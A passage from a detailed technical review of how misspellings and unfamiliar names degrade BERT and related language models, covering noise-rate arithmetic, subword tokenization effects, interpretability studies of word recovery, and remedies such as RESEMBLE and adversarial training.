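Differences in training seem the most likely cause. The training reviews contained typos too, so the scores depend on how well BERT learned from misspelled text, and training settings that work for clean text may not be sufficient. About half of the IMDB reviews are favourable, so a program that called every review favourable would have an F1 of 0.67, if F1 is computed for the favourable reviews. Kumar and colleagues' BERT scored below this from 10% noise onwards, which looks more like a failure to learn the task than difficulty with misspelled words after learning it.

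Review length may also contribute. Misspelled words break into more pieces, and BERT accepts at most 512 pieces, so a long review can lose its ending. A lower limit, which practitioners often set to save time, would cut off more. But length can't explain the gap on SST-2, whose texts are single sentences.

The results may also contain some mistakes or chance variation. Kumar and colleagues report the similarity score at 20% noise as 0.29 in one table and 0.39 in another.

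The later IMDB figures are more believable. Three other models in the same paper, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, scored between 0.865 and 0.905 at 10% noise, close to BERT's 0.882. Typos should also do less harm to a whole review than to a single sentence, because a review usually expresses the opinion more than once, but in the earlier paper the whole reviews did worse.

Bagla and colleagues found large losses on other tasks too. At 10% noise, BERT's F1 fell from 71.8 to 55.2 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 94.5 to 85.0 on the CoNLL-2003 entity recognition task. RoBERTa's fell from 82.4 to 68.6 and from 96.1 to 91.2. The SQuAD figures are hard to interpret because the typos went into the passages as well, and the paper does not explain whether the correct answers have the same typos. If they don't, a model that marks exactly the right span can still lose credit because the spelling doesn't match.

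These scores don't measure how a model trained on clean text performs when it first encounters typos, which is the more common situation in practice. Training on noisy text helps models handle misspellings, so the losses could be larger without it.

### From characters to words

Replacing 10% of the characters damages far more than 10% of the words. If each character is wrong with probability c, a word of n letters is intact only when all n letters are right. The expected share of damaged words is therefore

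1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

For five-letter words and 10% noise, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or about 41% of the words.

| Characters replaced | Three-letter words damaged | Five-letter words damaged | Eight-letter words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% |

Misspellings affect long words most, and long words tend to carry more of the meaning than words like "the" and "of". Kumar and colleagues give this example of a sentence with 5% noise: "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee". Four of its 77 letters are wrong, which is enough to misspell four of its twelve words.

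People make fewer mistakes than this. Typists in the NoiseQA experiment mistyped 1.78% of characters, which affected 7.42% of words. The formula predicts 8.6% for five-letter words, so it is a reasonable guide even though real errors don't fall independently on each letter.

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, used essays in which teachers or annotators had corrected every error. The share of words and punctuation marks that needed correcting was 4.7% for native English-speaking students and between 6.6% and 11.7% for three groups of learners. These rates include grammar and punctuation errors, so misspellings alone must be rarer.

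Even the lowest noise level that Kumar and colleagues tried, 2.5% of characters, damages about 12% of five-letter words, which is as large a share as the most error-prone of these groups got wrong for any reason. At this level, their BERT's score fell from 0.89 to 0.86 on SST-2, from 0.89 to 0.84 on STS-B and from 0.93 to 0.85 on IMDB. These figures are more relevant to ordinary writing than the ones at 10%, although the IMDB figure is doubtful for the reasons above.

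Some tasks can tolerate many misspellings. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), describes a 2007 experiment in which Sumeet Agarwal and others used classifiers much older than BERT to sort documents by topic. With up to 40% of the words misspelled, accuracy fell less than expected, probably because many of the misspelled words were uninformative and plenty of clues to the topic remained. The survey also cites tests by Moradi and Samwald in which RoBERTa lost 33% of its accuracy in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis when the text contained artificial typos.

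### The errors people make

Most experiments use artificial typos, because real ones are hard to collect along with a correct version of the text. For *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays, then inserted them into other texts. Of the roughly 40 German errors they examined closely, 34% came from spelling the word by its sound, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another 32% left out a letter. Kumar and colleagues' recipe produces only slips onto a neighbouring key, so it includes neither kind of error.

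This would matter a lot if models were much more sensitive to some kinds of error than to others. Náplava and colleagues tested this with a program that inserts eight kinds of error, including misspellings, wrong word endings, missing spaces and changed word order. They measured how often each kind occurs in a group's essays, and the program keeps those proportions at any overall error rate. They tried rates of up to 30% of words on grammatical analysis, entity recognition and translation.

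Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the rate of errors in the text rose. It fell by similar amounts for groups with different mixtures of errors when the overall rate was the same, so Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. They did find exceptions, such as the loss of capital letters, which are crucial for recognising names in English. Putting the whole test set in lower case cut their recogniser's F1 from 91.68 to 49.01.

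The task matters more. When the text had as many errors as essays by people learning Czech, mistakes in identifying parts of speech rose about eightfold, while mistakes in lemmatisation, which means giving the dictionary form of each word, rose about twentyfold. A system can label a misspelled word as a verb without identifying which verb it is, but to produce the dictionary form it has to get every letter right.

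The NoiseQA experiment provides the best evidence on how real typing errors affect BERT. Three people retyped 1,190 SQuAD questions, and Ravichander and colleagues compared the results with artificial neighbouring-key typos in the same questions. The passages stayed clean, and the models had trained on clean text.

| Version of the questions | Words changed | BERT's F1 | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
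| Original | 0% | 84.66 | 84.42 |
| Retyped by people | 7.42% | 81.84 | 83.37 |
| Artificial typos | 23.93% | 73.64 | 76.97 |

BERT lost 2.8 points with the real typos and 11.0 with the artificial ones. (The paper's text gives the smaller loss as 2.4, which doesn't match its table.) The artificial typos caused about four times the loss mostly because they changed more than three times as many words. For every 1% of words changed, BERT lost about 0.38 points with the real typos and 0.46 with the artificial ones. RoBERTa lost 0.14 and 0.31 points by the same measure, which suggests that real typos harm it less than artificial ones. However, it lost only about one point in total on the retyped questions, and a difference that small is not very reliable with 1,190 questions.

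The average loss of 2.8 points also understates the effect of typos, because only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the original. BERT's answers to the identical questions can't have changed, so the whole loss came from the questions that differed, where it averaged 5.5 points.

Two features of the experiment bias this estimate in opposite directions. The typists couldn't see their own text, so they left in slips that most people would notice and fix. But they could see the original question, so they hardly ever made the mistakes that come from not knowing how to spell a word or a name, which are the ones people are least likely to correct before pressing "enter".

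### Lists of common misspellings

Ravichander and colleagues also used Wikipedia's list of common English misspellings, filtered to keep only likely keyboard errors. This left 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words. When they put these into 2,716 questions that contained at least one of the words, BERT's F1 was 78.6, which they describe as a drop of 6.1 points.

The 6.1-point drop is close to the 5.5 points lost when a retyped question has at least one change, but the baseline is puzzling. The drop fits BERT's score of 84.66 on the 1,190 questions in the retyping experiment, but the 2,716 questions can't all come from that set. If they come from the full SQuAD development set, where this BERT scored 88.8, the true loss could be nearer ten points. Either way, familiar misspellings clearly lower BERT's score, even though some of them must have appeared in its training text.

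Sperduti and Moreo call errors like these "hybrid" because people made them but researchers moved them into new sentences. They know of only one measurement of how much hybrid errors harm unprotected systems, by Belinkov and Bisk. They seem to have overlooked another, the NoiseQA test with Wikipedia's list.

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems from before BERT and scored them with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Their own system for translating German scored 34.79 on clean text, 14.02 with misspellings from their lists, and 6.40 with neighbouring-key typos. Sperduti and Moreo take results like this to mean that artificial errors, such as the typos, are more harmful than hybrid ones, such as the listed misspellings.

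The comparison is unfair, though, because the neighbouring-key typos affected every word in the text, while Belinkov and Bisk could insert a real misspelling only for words that had one listed, about 40% of the words in the German test. Per damaged word, the real misspellings lowered BLEU more, but this doesn't prove that they are worse either, because a score that starts at 34.79 and can't go below zero has to fall more slowly as the damage accumulates. To find out which kind of error is worse, someone would have to insert both kinds into the same number of words, ideally the same words.

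### Typos in search queries

Misspellings hurt performance most in search. Many search engines use a BERT-style model called a dense retriever, which turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A second BERT-style model, the re-ranker, may then improve the order of the top passages by processing each one together with the query.

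In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) tested both on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real queries from Bing. They put one random typo into each of 6,980 queries, always in a word of more than three letters. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if it is not in the top ten. The table gives the average scores, with BM25, a traditional keyword search, for comparison.

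| System | Clean queries | One typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| BERT re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |

On average, a single typo cut the retriever's score by more than half and removed nearly all of its advantage over keyword search.

Part of the re-ranker's loss comes from the retriever, because the re-ranker can only reorder the passages the retriever returns. The retriever's top thousand passages included the relevant one for 94.0% of clean queries but only 71.2% of queries with typos. That relative drop of about a quarter could account for much of the re-ranker's 34% loss.

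A typo does more damage in retrieval than in reading comprehension, for two reasons. MS MARCO queries have only about six words, so one typo affects about a sixth of the query. The retriever also has to pick the right passage out of millions, whereas a reading comprehension model is given the right passage and can use the correctly spelled words in the question to find the answer.

The kind of typo made little difference. The retriever scored 0.154 with a missing letter and between 0.137 and 0.140 with an extra letter, a wrong letter, two swapped letters or a neighbouring-key slip. This matches Náplava and colleagues' findings and strengthens the suspicion that neighbouring-key slips stood out in Sun and colleagues' experiment because there were more of them to test.

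The choice of word matters much more. For about 300 queries, the typo improved the ranking, usually because it fell on an unimportant word. In a later paper, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) avoided putting typos in very common words such as "the". They made ten versions of each query and averaged the results. A BERT retriever's score fell from 0.325 to 0.136, a loss of 58%, and BM25's fell from 0.187 to 0.095. Two retrievers with more elaborate training lost less, 39% and 44%.

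Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, tested more directly whether it matters which words are misspelled. They used a mixture of random letter changes, neighbouring-key slips and misspellings from a list, and applied them to three kinds of words in the question. The third kind was a run of words that also appears in the correct passage, such as "president of the united states", which is usually the name of an entity. The middle column uses the same scale as before. The right-hand column shows how often one of the top five passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions.

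| Place of the typos | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No typos | 0.281 | 67.3% |
| Any word | 0.151 | 49.5% |
| Any word except very common ones | 0.118 | 40.6% |
| Words shared with the passage | 0.105 | 38.9% |

Typos in names and other distinctive phrases did the most harm, though only slightly more than typos in content words generally. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also found that performance fell more when the misspelled word was rare in the training queries. They suggest this is why names are so vulnerable, since names in the test questions are less likely than other words to have appeared in training.

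MS MARCO contains a few real typos that its creators missed, including one in a name. For the Bing query "sydeny climate", Zhuang and Zuccon's ordinary BERT retriever did not return the relevant passage about Sydney in its first thousand results.

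## Why can one wrong letter change the output?

BERT receives a word as vectors for the subwords that WordPiece splits it into, not as letters, so a small change in spelling can be a large change in the input. In one film review, a search run by Sun and colleagues changed "inspire" to "inspird", which WordPiece splits into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". None of these pieces is related in meaning to "inspire". Sun and colleagues offered this as one explanation for BERT's sensitivity to typos. Kumar and colleagues went further and concluded that WordPiece's handling of misspelled words caused the drop in BERT's scores.

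A typo puts a wrong letter into a word and also changes where WordPiece splits it. Most of the early evidence can't be used to separate the effects of these two changes.

### Lost, kept and added pieces

The most detailed study of the splitting is by Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* Their test, called CoLeS, compares the pieces of a correctly spelled word, S, with the pieces of its misspelled version, S̃. It defines three sets:

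- the overlap set, O = S ∩ S̃, contains the pieces that survive the misspelling
- the missing set, M = S − O, contains the original pieces that are gone
- the additive set, A = S̃ − O, contains the new pieces.

Repeated pieces count separately. The sets sort misspellings into categories:

| Change | Missing | Overlap | Additive | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty → taaasty | tasty | none | ta, aa, sty | whole-word entry lost |
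| stun → stunn | s, tun | none | stu, nn | all pieces lost |
| effectiveness → efectiveness | effect | iveness | efe, ct | some pieces survive |
| hilarious → hilariousss | none | hil, ario, us | s, s | pieces only added |

(The paper has "ect" instead of "ct", but that would spell "efeectiveness".) A misspelling can also remove a piece without adding any, but Li and colleagues left this case out because it rarely occurs.

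Li and colleagues took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and gave each one a neighbouring-key typo or a swap of two letters, always in the middle of the word. They also collected words with repeated letters, such as "amazinggg", from 1.6 million tweets. The models received each word without a surrounding sentence. The researchers averaged the vectors of each word's pieces and computed the cosine similarity between the clean and misspelled versions, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

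| What happened to the pieces | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word entry lost | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| All pieces lost | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Some pieces survive | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Pieces only added | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Baseline: clean word and "the" | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The baseline is necessary because these models' vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated words. BERT's average similarity reaches the baseline only when the misspelling keeps every original piece. In the other three categories, the clean word is closer on average to "the" than to its misspelling.

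"The" is a poor baseline for judging how much of the meaning BERT loses. Both "the" and "tasty" are single vocabulary entries, whereas the vector for "taaasty" is an average over three fragments. Some of the distance probably comes from comparing one piece with several, whatever they mean. A fairer baseline would be an unrelated word that WordPiece splits into as many pieces. Similarity also rises almost automatically when the two spellings share more pieces, because related vectors go into both averages.

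A second test avoids these problems. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then selected the words that each model classified correctly when spelled properly. After a typo was added, BERT still classified 59% of them correctly if the word had a single whole-word entry and lost it. For words originally split into several pieces, the figure was 66% if all the pieces were lost and 79% if some survived. Guessing would get about half right, so when the whole-word entry is lost, BERT does only a little better than guessing on isolated words.

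Typos often caused such losses. For BERT, 36% of typos destroyed a whole-word entry and another 14% destroyed every piece of a word that had several. No typo only added pieces, so the 0.69 in the table comes entirely from words like "hilariousss", which people usually spell that way on purpose. But an accidental extra letter at the end of a word can also leave the original pieces intact. Sun and colleagues mention "robustnesss", which becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s". This may partly explain why extra letters did the least damage in their experiment.

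In ordinary text, probably more than 36% of typos stop a word from matching its whole-word vocabulary entry, because most common words are single entries. A wrong letter in the middle of such a word always prevents that match.

### Looking a word up or working it out

Li and colleagues explain the low score for whole-word entries with a distinction that Valentin Hofmann and others drew in 2021. A model can get the meaning of a word like "tasty" directly from its entry, whose vector pretraining has adjusted at every occurrence of the word. This is the storage route. If a word has no entry, the model has to work out a meaning from the word's pieces, which is the computation route. A typo in "tasty" forces BERT onto the computation route with pieces that are poorly suited to it.

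This predicts that losing a single entry should be worse than losing several pieces, and the similarities fit this prediction for all three models. The sentiment results are less clear. With typos, RoBERTa did slightly better when it lost a single entry (60%) than when it lost several pieces (57%). With repeated letters, BERT also did better when it lost a single entry (54% against 47%).

Kumar and colleagues argue that BERT fails on misspelled words because the pieces they are split into have different meanings. In "natuee", for example, the piece "nat" has no connection with nature. But WordPiece also splits correctly spelled words in misleading places. In an example from Li and colleagues, "uneventful" becomes "uneven", "##tf" and "##ul", although its meaning is unrelated to "uneven". The misspelling "uneventfull" keeps the first two pieces, and was among the ten cases in its category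 whose vectors changed least. Misleading pieces therefore seem to do little harm if they often appeared together in the training data. Misspellings more likely cause errors because their combinations of pieces are new or rare.

Extra pieces also do harm, even when all the original ones remain. Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three stretched spellings that differ only in how often the same piece recurs, like "amazinggggg" and "amazingggggg". For 17 of these words, similarity fell every time the number of extra pieces rose. With three spellings per word, chance would produce this pattern for about four. Extra pieces did more harm between the original pieces, where BERT got 74% of the words right, than at the end, where it got 91% right.

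All of this concerns words on their own, which are an unusual input for a model trained on passages. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) reports that text-generating models that use subwords can't reliably tell real words from invented ones outside a plausible context, even when the real words are common and correctly spelled. One small subword model scored 67% on common words, where guessing would give 50%, while models that read single characters were nearly perfect. CoLeS may therefore exaggerate how much meaning BERT loses in a sentence.

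### Changing the tokenizer

If WordPiece causes the problem, switching to a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into vocabulary entries) should help. Kumar and colleagues tried two others on their sentence-similarity task. One splits text only at spaces, and the other cuts words into runs of up to six letters.

| Characters replaced | WordPiece | Spaces only | Runs of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
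| 0% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Both alternatives did worse at every noise level, and their scores were already 0.16 to 0.20 lower on clean text (first row). This was to be expected, because Kumar and colleagues changed the tokenizer only for fine-tuning and testing, and did not pretrain BERT again. Many of the new units are not in BERT's vocabulary and turn into the "unknown" marker. Between clean text and 20% noise, all three versions lost about the same amount, 0.47 to 0.50. The experiment shows that BERT needs the kind of pieces it was trained on, but not whether a BERT trained with another tokenizer would handle typos better.

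Sun and colleagues tested BERT alongside two older classifiers built on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. One also had vectors for short runs of letters, and Sun and colleagues conclude that letter information makes a model more robust.

Both classifiers beat BERT on the misspelled sentences, but that is weak evidence because the search had tailored the typos to BERT. Comparing the two classifiers with each other is fairer, and they hardly differ. The one with letter information led by 0.3 points on clean text, 0.8 with one typo and 0.1 with three. Out of 872 sentences, half a point is about four.

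In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) ran a better experiment by training BERT and a character-based model on the same text for the same number of steps. The character-based model replaces BERT's WordPiece vocabulary with a small network that turns the letters of each word into a single vector, and is otherwise the same as BERT. When they misspelled 40% of the words in a medical test set, the character-based model's lead over BERT grew from under 1 point to about 5.

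*CharBERT* (2020) compares another model that has letter-level components with a similar control, a version without them trained on the same data for the same number of steps. On texts with misspellings chosen to cause errors, ordinary BERT's performance dropped by more than 30%. The control did moderately better, and the version with letter-level components dropped least. Both experiments support the subword explanation, since each model differed from its control mainly in whether it could use the letters. The control's advantage over BERT suggests that part of BERT's weakness comes from its training rather than its tokenizer.

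Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough version of Kumar and colleagues' experiment in *TokSuite*. They trained fourteen text-generating models, each with about a billion parameters, that differ only in their tokenizers. One of these is multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer. The test has simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, including spelling errors.

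Two tokenizers were substantially more robust than the standard subword methods. One, from a model called ByT5, has no learned vocabulary and splits text into bytes, which in English means letters. The model using it was robust despite being trained on far less text. All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, but because ByT5's tokens are so short, its share came to only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model using Gemma 2's tokenizer. The second robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, does use subwords, but it looks ahead and revises its cuts instead of greedily taking the longest match. The choice of tokenizer can therefore make a real difference to robustness, but splitting words into pieces doesn't have to make a model fragile.

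### Can the context fill in the word?

Even if the pieces of a misspelled word are useless, the rest of the sentence may show which word belongs there. BERT learned in pretraining to predict hidden pieces from their context, so it should be good at this.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied text in which the inner letters of every word are scrambled, as in the internet meme about a supposed Cambridge study. They sorted the inner letters alphabetically, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". This makes some words identical, such as "form" and "from", which both become "form", so a model can tell them apart only from context.

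Such collisions involve few words. Among nearly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 had the same scrambled form as another word. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raised the number to 13,904, or about 1.3%.

Sperduti and Moreo tested whether context is enough to identify the right word in these cases. In every sentence with such a word, they replaced it with BERT's blank marker and checked which of the possible words BERT gave the highest probability. This was the correct word in 96.58% of 2.6 million sentences when only the inner letters were sorted, and in 97.01% of 36 million when all the letters were sorted. Accuracy was low for a few sets of words, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", where it was only 39%.

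These figures show how much information the context holds, but not that BERT can read misspelled text. The other words in each sentence were spelled correctly, and BERT had to choose from a handful of candidates rather than its whole vocabulary. It was also given an explicit blank, whereas a real typo leaves misleading pieces in that position with nothing to mark them as wrong. Word frequency may also contribute to BERT's accuracy. "From" is much more common than "form", so a program that ignored the context and always chose the more common word would often be right. Sperduti and Moreo found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy, but they did not report how such a program would score.

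They then trained three small BERTs from scratch on Wikipedia: one on normal text, one on text with each word's inner letters sorted, and one on text with all of each word's letters sorted. They left words of fewer than four letters unchanged. Each model had its own WordPiece vocabulary. The table shows the models' average scores on the GLUE tasks, out of 1.

| Training steps | Normal text | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
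|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.675 | 0.694 |
| 1 million | – | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| 1.5 million | – | 0.705 | 0.692 |
| 2 million | – | 0.709 | 0.694 |

The average losses are small, and with four times the training, the model with sorted inner letters nearly matched the normal model. But the normal model might also have improved with more training, and Sperduti and Moreo don't report a longer run for it. The loss was large on CoLA, where the model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. There the normal model scored 0.195 and the others 0.106 and 0.072 after the same number of steps. Word endings carry much of English grammar, and sorting the letters breaks them up, which might explain the loss. All three scores are low, however, so none of these small models had learned the task well.

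Sperduti and Moreo point out that people don't read scrambled words this way. "People" always becomes "pelope" in the sorted text, and "pelope" is frequent enough to get its own vocabulary entry, so the model treats it as another name for the same thing. The experiment amounts to training BERT on text in a fairly consistent code, which it learns almost as well as English. This supports the idea that BERT struggles with misspellings because their pieces are unfamiliar. Real typos follow no consistent code, since the same word can be misspelled in dozens of ways, most of them rare.

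In running text, how much context helps with real misspellings depends on the task. Li and colleagues put neighbouring-key typos into whole texts and found that BERT's accuracy fell from 93% to 66% on film reviews, but only from 95% to 88% on sorting news stories by topic. A news story usually has many words that indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective.

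### Where the word comes back together

Since 2024, several groups have looked inside text-generating models to see where in the network a damaged word regains its meaning. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested unusual word splits separately from typos. They used Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers, and words that are single entries in its vocabulary. They either split a word in an unusual place, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts", or added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the word's last piece was closer to the original word's entry than to any other.

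| Change to the word | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cut, correct letters | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Typo | about 40% | 66% |

The model failed to recover about 7% of the words when they were split into unusual pieces and 34% when they contained a typo. In this model, the wrong letters therefore cause most of the difficulty. Recovery was only slightly worse without the preceding 100 tokens of context, so it depended mainly on the pieces themselves.

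Kaplan and colleagues describe the recovery in two steps. In the first few layers, attention (which moves information between positions) gathers the earlier pieces of the word at its last piece. The feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, then supply a vector for the whole word. To test whether the model needs that vector, they asked it for the capitals of countries. It answered 95% correctly with the country's name whole and 88% with the name cut in two. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they deleted the same number of outputs at random.

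Other models can still perform well when words are split much further. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. Two of them, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while the third, with 3 billion, lost more than 30. In the early layers, removing the words that the models had recovered from the characters sharply reduced accuracy. Removing them in later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used them.

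A model can fail to recover a word from its pieces even when every letter is right. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that Llama2-7B handles "ad" plus "vanced" almost as well as the whole word "advanced", but not "advance" plus "d". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. So keeping a large, meaningful piece doesn't always work, although it helped in Li and colleagues' tests. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined. The process took one to five layers in most models, but five to ten in those that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, as BERT does. They tested only correctly spelled words, so the number of layers could be different for typos.

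Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for individual units that respond to the typo itself. They compared "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", with the correct "young", both whole and split into two pieces, "y" and "oung". Units that responded more strongly to the typo than to either correct version appeared in the middle layers of every model, and also in the early or late layers, depending on the model family.

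Switching off the 0.5% of units with the strongest response lowered the smallest Gemma 2 model's accuracy on text with typos from 86% to 73%, while switching off random units had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean text fell even more, from 100% to 84%, so these units are not specific to repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish units that repair the damage from units that are only affected by it.

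The effect of a damaged word spreads to other positions in the text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, gave five models questions with shuffled letters or replaced words. They then substituted vectors from the clean questions at some positions and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. In the early layers, the substitution changed the score most at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at the undamaged words, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. By then, repairing the misspelled word's vector has little effect because other positions have already used information from it. Shuffling a word's letters did less harm than deleting the word, so even badly misspelled words gave the models some usable information.

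If BERT works in a similar way, a typo in a question changes the vectors of the passage, which changes the scores that decide which span becomes the answer. BERT may also have an advantage in repairing the misspelled word because it can use the words that follow. The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so their vectors at a misspelled word can draw only on what came before it.

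## What reduces the failures, and at what cost?

### A second run with a familiar name

The Bombay group's coreference model gained 11 points when each document contained its most favourable name. Nobody can pick that name in practice, because picking it requires the correct answers. The remedy in *What's in a Name?*, RESEMBLE, instead runs the model a second time with a name that it usually handles well. It needs no further training:

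1. An automatic tagger marks the names of the chosen type and gives its confidence.
2. A program copies the text and puts a familiar name in place of the marked one.
3. The model processes both versions.
4. A formula combines the two sets of probabilities.

For coreference, the familiar names were George Bush, Bill Clinton and Ehud Barak, the three people who appeared most often in the training data. For paraphrase detection, they were Microsoft, Nasdaq and IBM.

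Let P(y | x) be the probability of label y for the original text, P(y | x′) its probability for the copy, and c the tagger's confidence. Each label gets the score

S(y) = (1 − c) · P(y | x) + c · √(P(y | x) · P(y | x′)),

and dividing by the sum of the scores turns them back into probabilities. The first term covers the possibility that the tagger marked the wrong words, which would make the copy worthless. The second is the geometric mean of the two predictions.

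Suppose there are two labels and the correct one gets 0.45 on the original text, so the model would choose the wrong one. On the copy the correct label gets 0.80, and the tagger's confidence is 0.9. Then

S(correct) = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.585

S(wrong) = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × √(0.55 × 0.20) = 0.353

and the correct label ends up with 0.585 / 0.938, or about 0.62.

An ordinary average of 0.45 and 0.80 would have given nearly the same result, but the two methods differ more when one prediction is very confident. If the copy gave the correct label 0.99, the ordinary average would be 0.72 and the geometric mean, after rescaling, 0.90. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so an overconfident prediction could determine the result even when the evidence is weak. To counter this, the Bombay group first flatten the original text's probabilities by taking their square roots and rescaling.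 In the example, this moves 0.45 to 0.475 and the final answer from 0.62 to 0.64. They don't flatten the copy's probabilities, which gives the familiar name somewhat more weight.

The table shows scores before and after, with one familiar name per text.

| Names in the text | Paraphrase detection (F1) | Grammar correction, people (F0.5) | Coreference resolution (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.80 → 85.16 | 50.93 → 51.81 | 76.47 → 76.87 |
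| Random | 85.53 → 85.48 | 49.96 → 51.47 | 76.37 → 76.78 |
| Worst of 50 | 79.90 → 82.71 | 36.51 → 47.09 | 60.91 → 68.31 |
| Best of 50 | 90.03 → 86.91 | 58.32 → 55.38 | 87.85 → 82.60 |

On coreference, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names shrank from 27 points to 14. The top score fell, but this matters little because no user can count on having the name that gets it. Average scores barely changed, except in grammar correction with random names, where they rose by 1.5 points.

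Some of this narrowing follows from the design. Once George Bush has replaced the person's name, the best and worst versions of a document are the same text, so one of the two predictions is identical for both. Using that prediction alone would make the output independent of the name, provided the tagger made no mistakes, but it would also discard any useful information in the original name. The test also reused the names that had most harmed the unprotected model, so a new search aimed at BERT with RESEMBLE would probably find names that push the worst-case figure below 68.31.

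The method needs a tagger and a second run of the model for every text. Using all three familiar names takes four runs and raised the worst coreference score only to 69.43, so one name seems enough. The method is suitable only when the name shouldn't affect the answer, so it would be a poor choice for a toxicity classifier that has to distinguish a comparison with Hitler from one with Gandhi. A news story that already mentions George Bush would also need a different stand-in.

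### Training models to lean less on names

Remedies applied during training add no computation when the model is in use. The most obvious is to train on copies of the data with other names in them. The Bombay group decided against this because it would considerably lengthen training for models like their grammar corrector. Ghaddar and colleagues cite two studies that tried it for entity recognition and got better scores on biomedical text with little training data. However, Ghaddar and colleagues knew of no work showing that it makes a model rely more on context. When An and Rudinger balanced the names in BERT's fine-tuning data, they could still easily detect its characteristic errors.

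Subramanian and Roth used their renamed documents only for testing. In training they altered the vectors instead. Their coreference system, which predates BERT, has a vector g for every expression that might refer to something. They computed the gradient of the system's error L with respect to each vector and took a step of fixed length in the direction that increases the error fastest:

g′ = g + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖, with ε = 1.

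Training then minimized the sum of 0.6 times the system's error on the ordinary vectors and 0.4 times its error on the shifted ones. An unfamiliar name also shifts the vectors, so training on harmful shifts might reduce the errors such names cause.

The technique helped the system cope slightly better with renaming. F1 rose from 72.96 to 73.23 on the original documents and from 71.84 to 72.32 on the renamed ones. The loss from renaming therefore fell from 1.12 points to 0.91, a small improvement for the extra computation at each training step. The significance threshold for these differences was p < 0.21, much looser than the usual 0.05. F1 also rose from 73.3 to 74.7 on a separate test of identifying which person a pronoun in a Wikipedia excerpt refers to, and that gain met the usual standard. The technique probably improved the system's coreference in general and did little to address the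 problem with names.

In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan and colleagues intervened earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They had found that SpanBERT, which learns by filling in runs of word pieces, handles unfamiliar names better than BERT. So they pretrained SpanBERT for 8,000 more steps in which it had to fill in whole names. Anyone can then fine-tune the resulting model as usual, with no extra computation.

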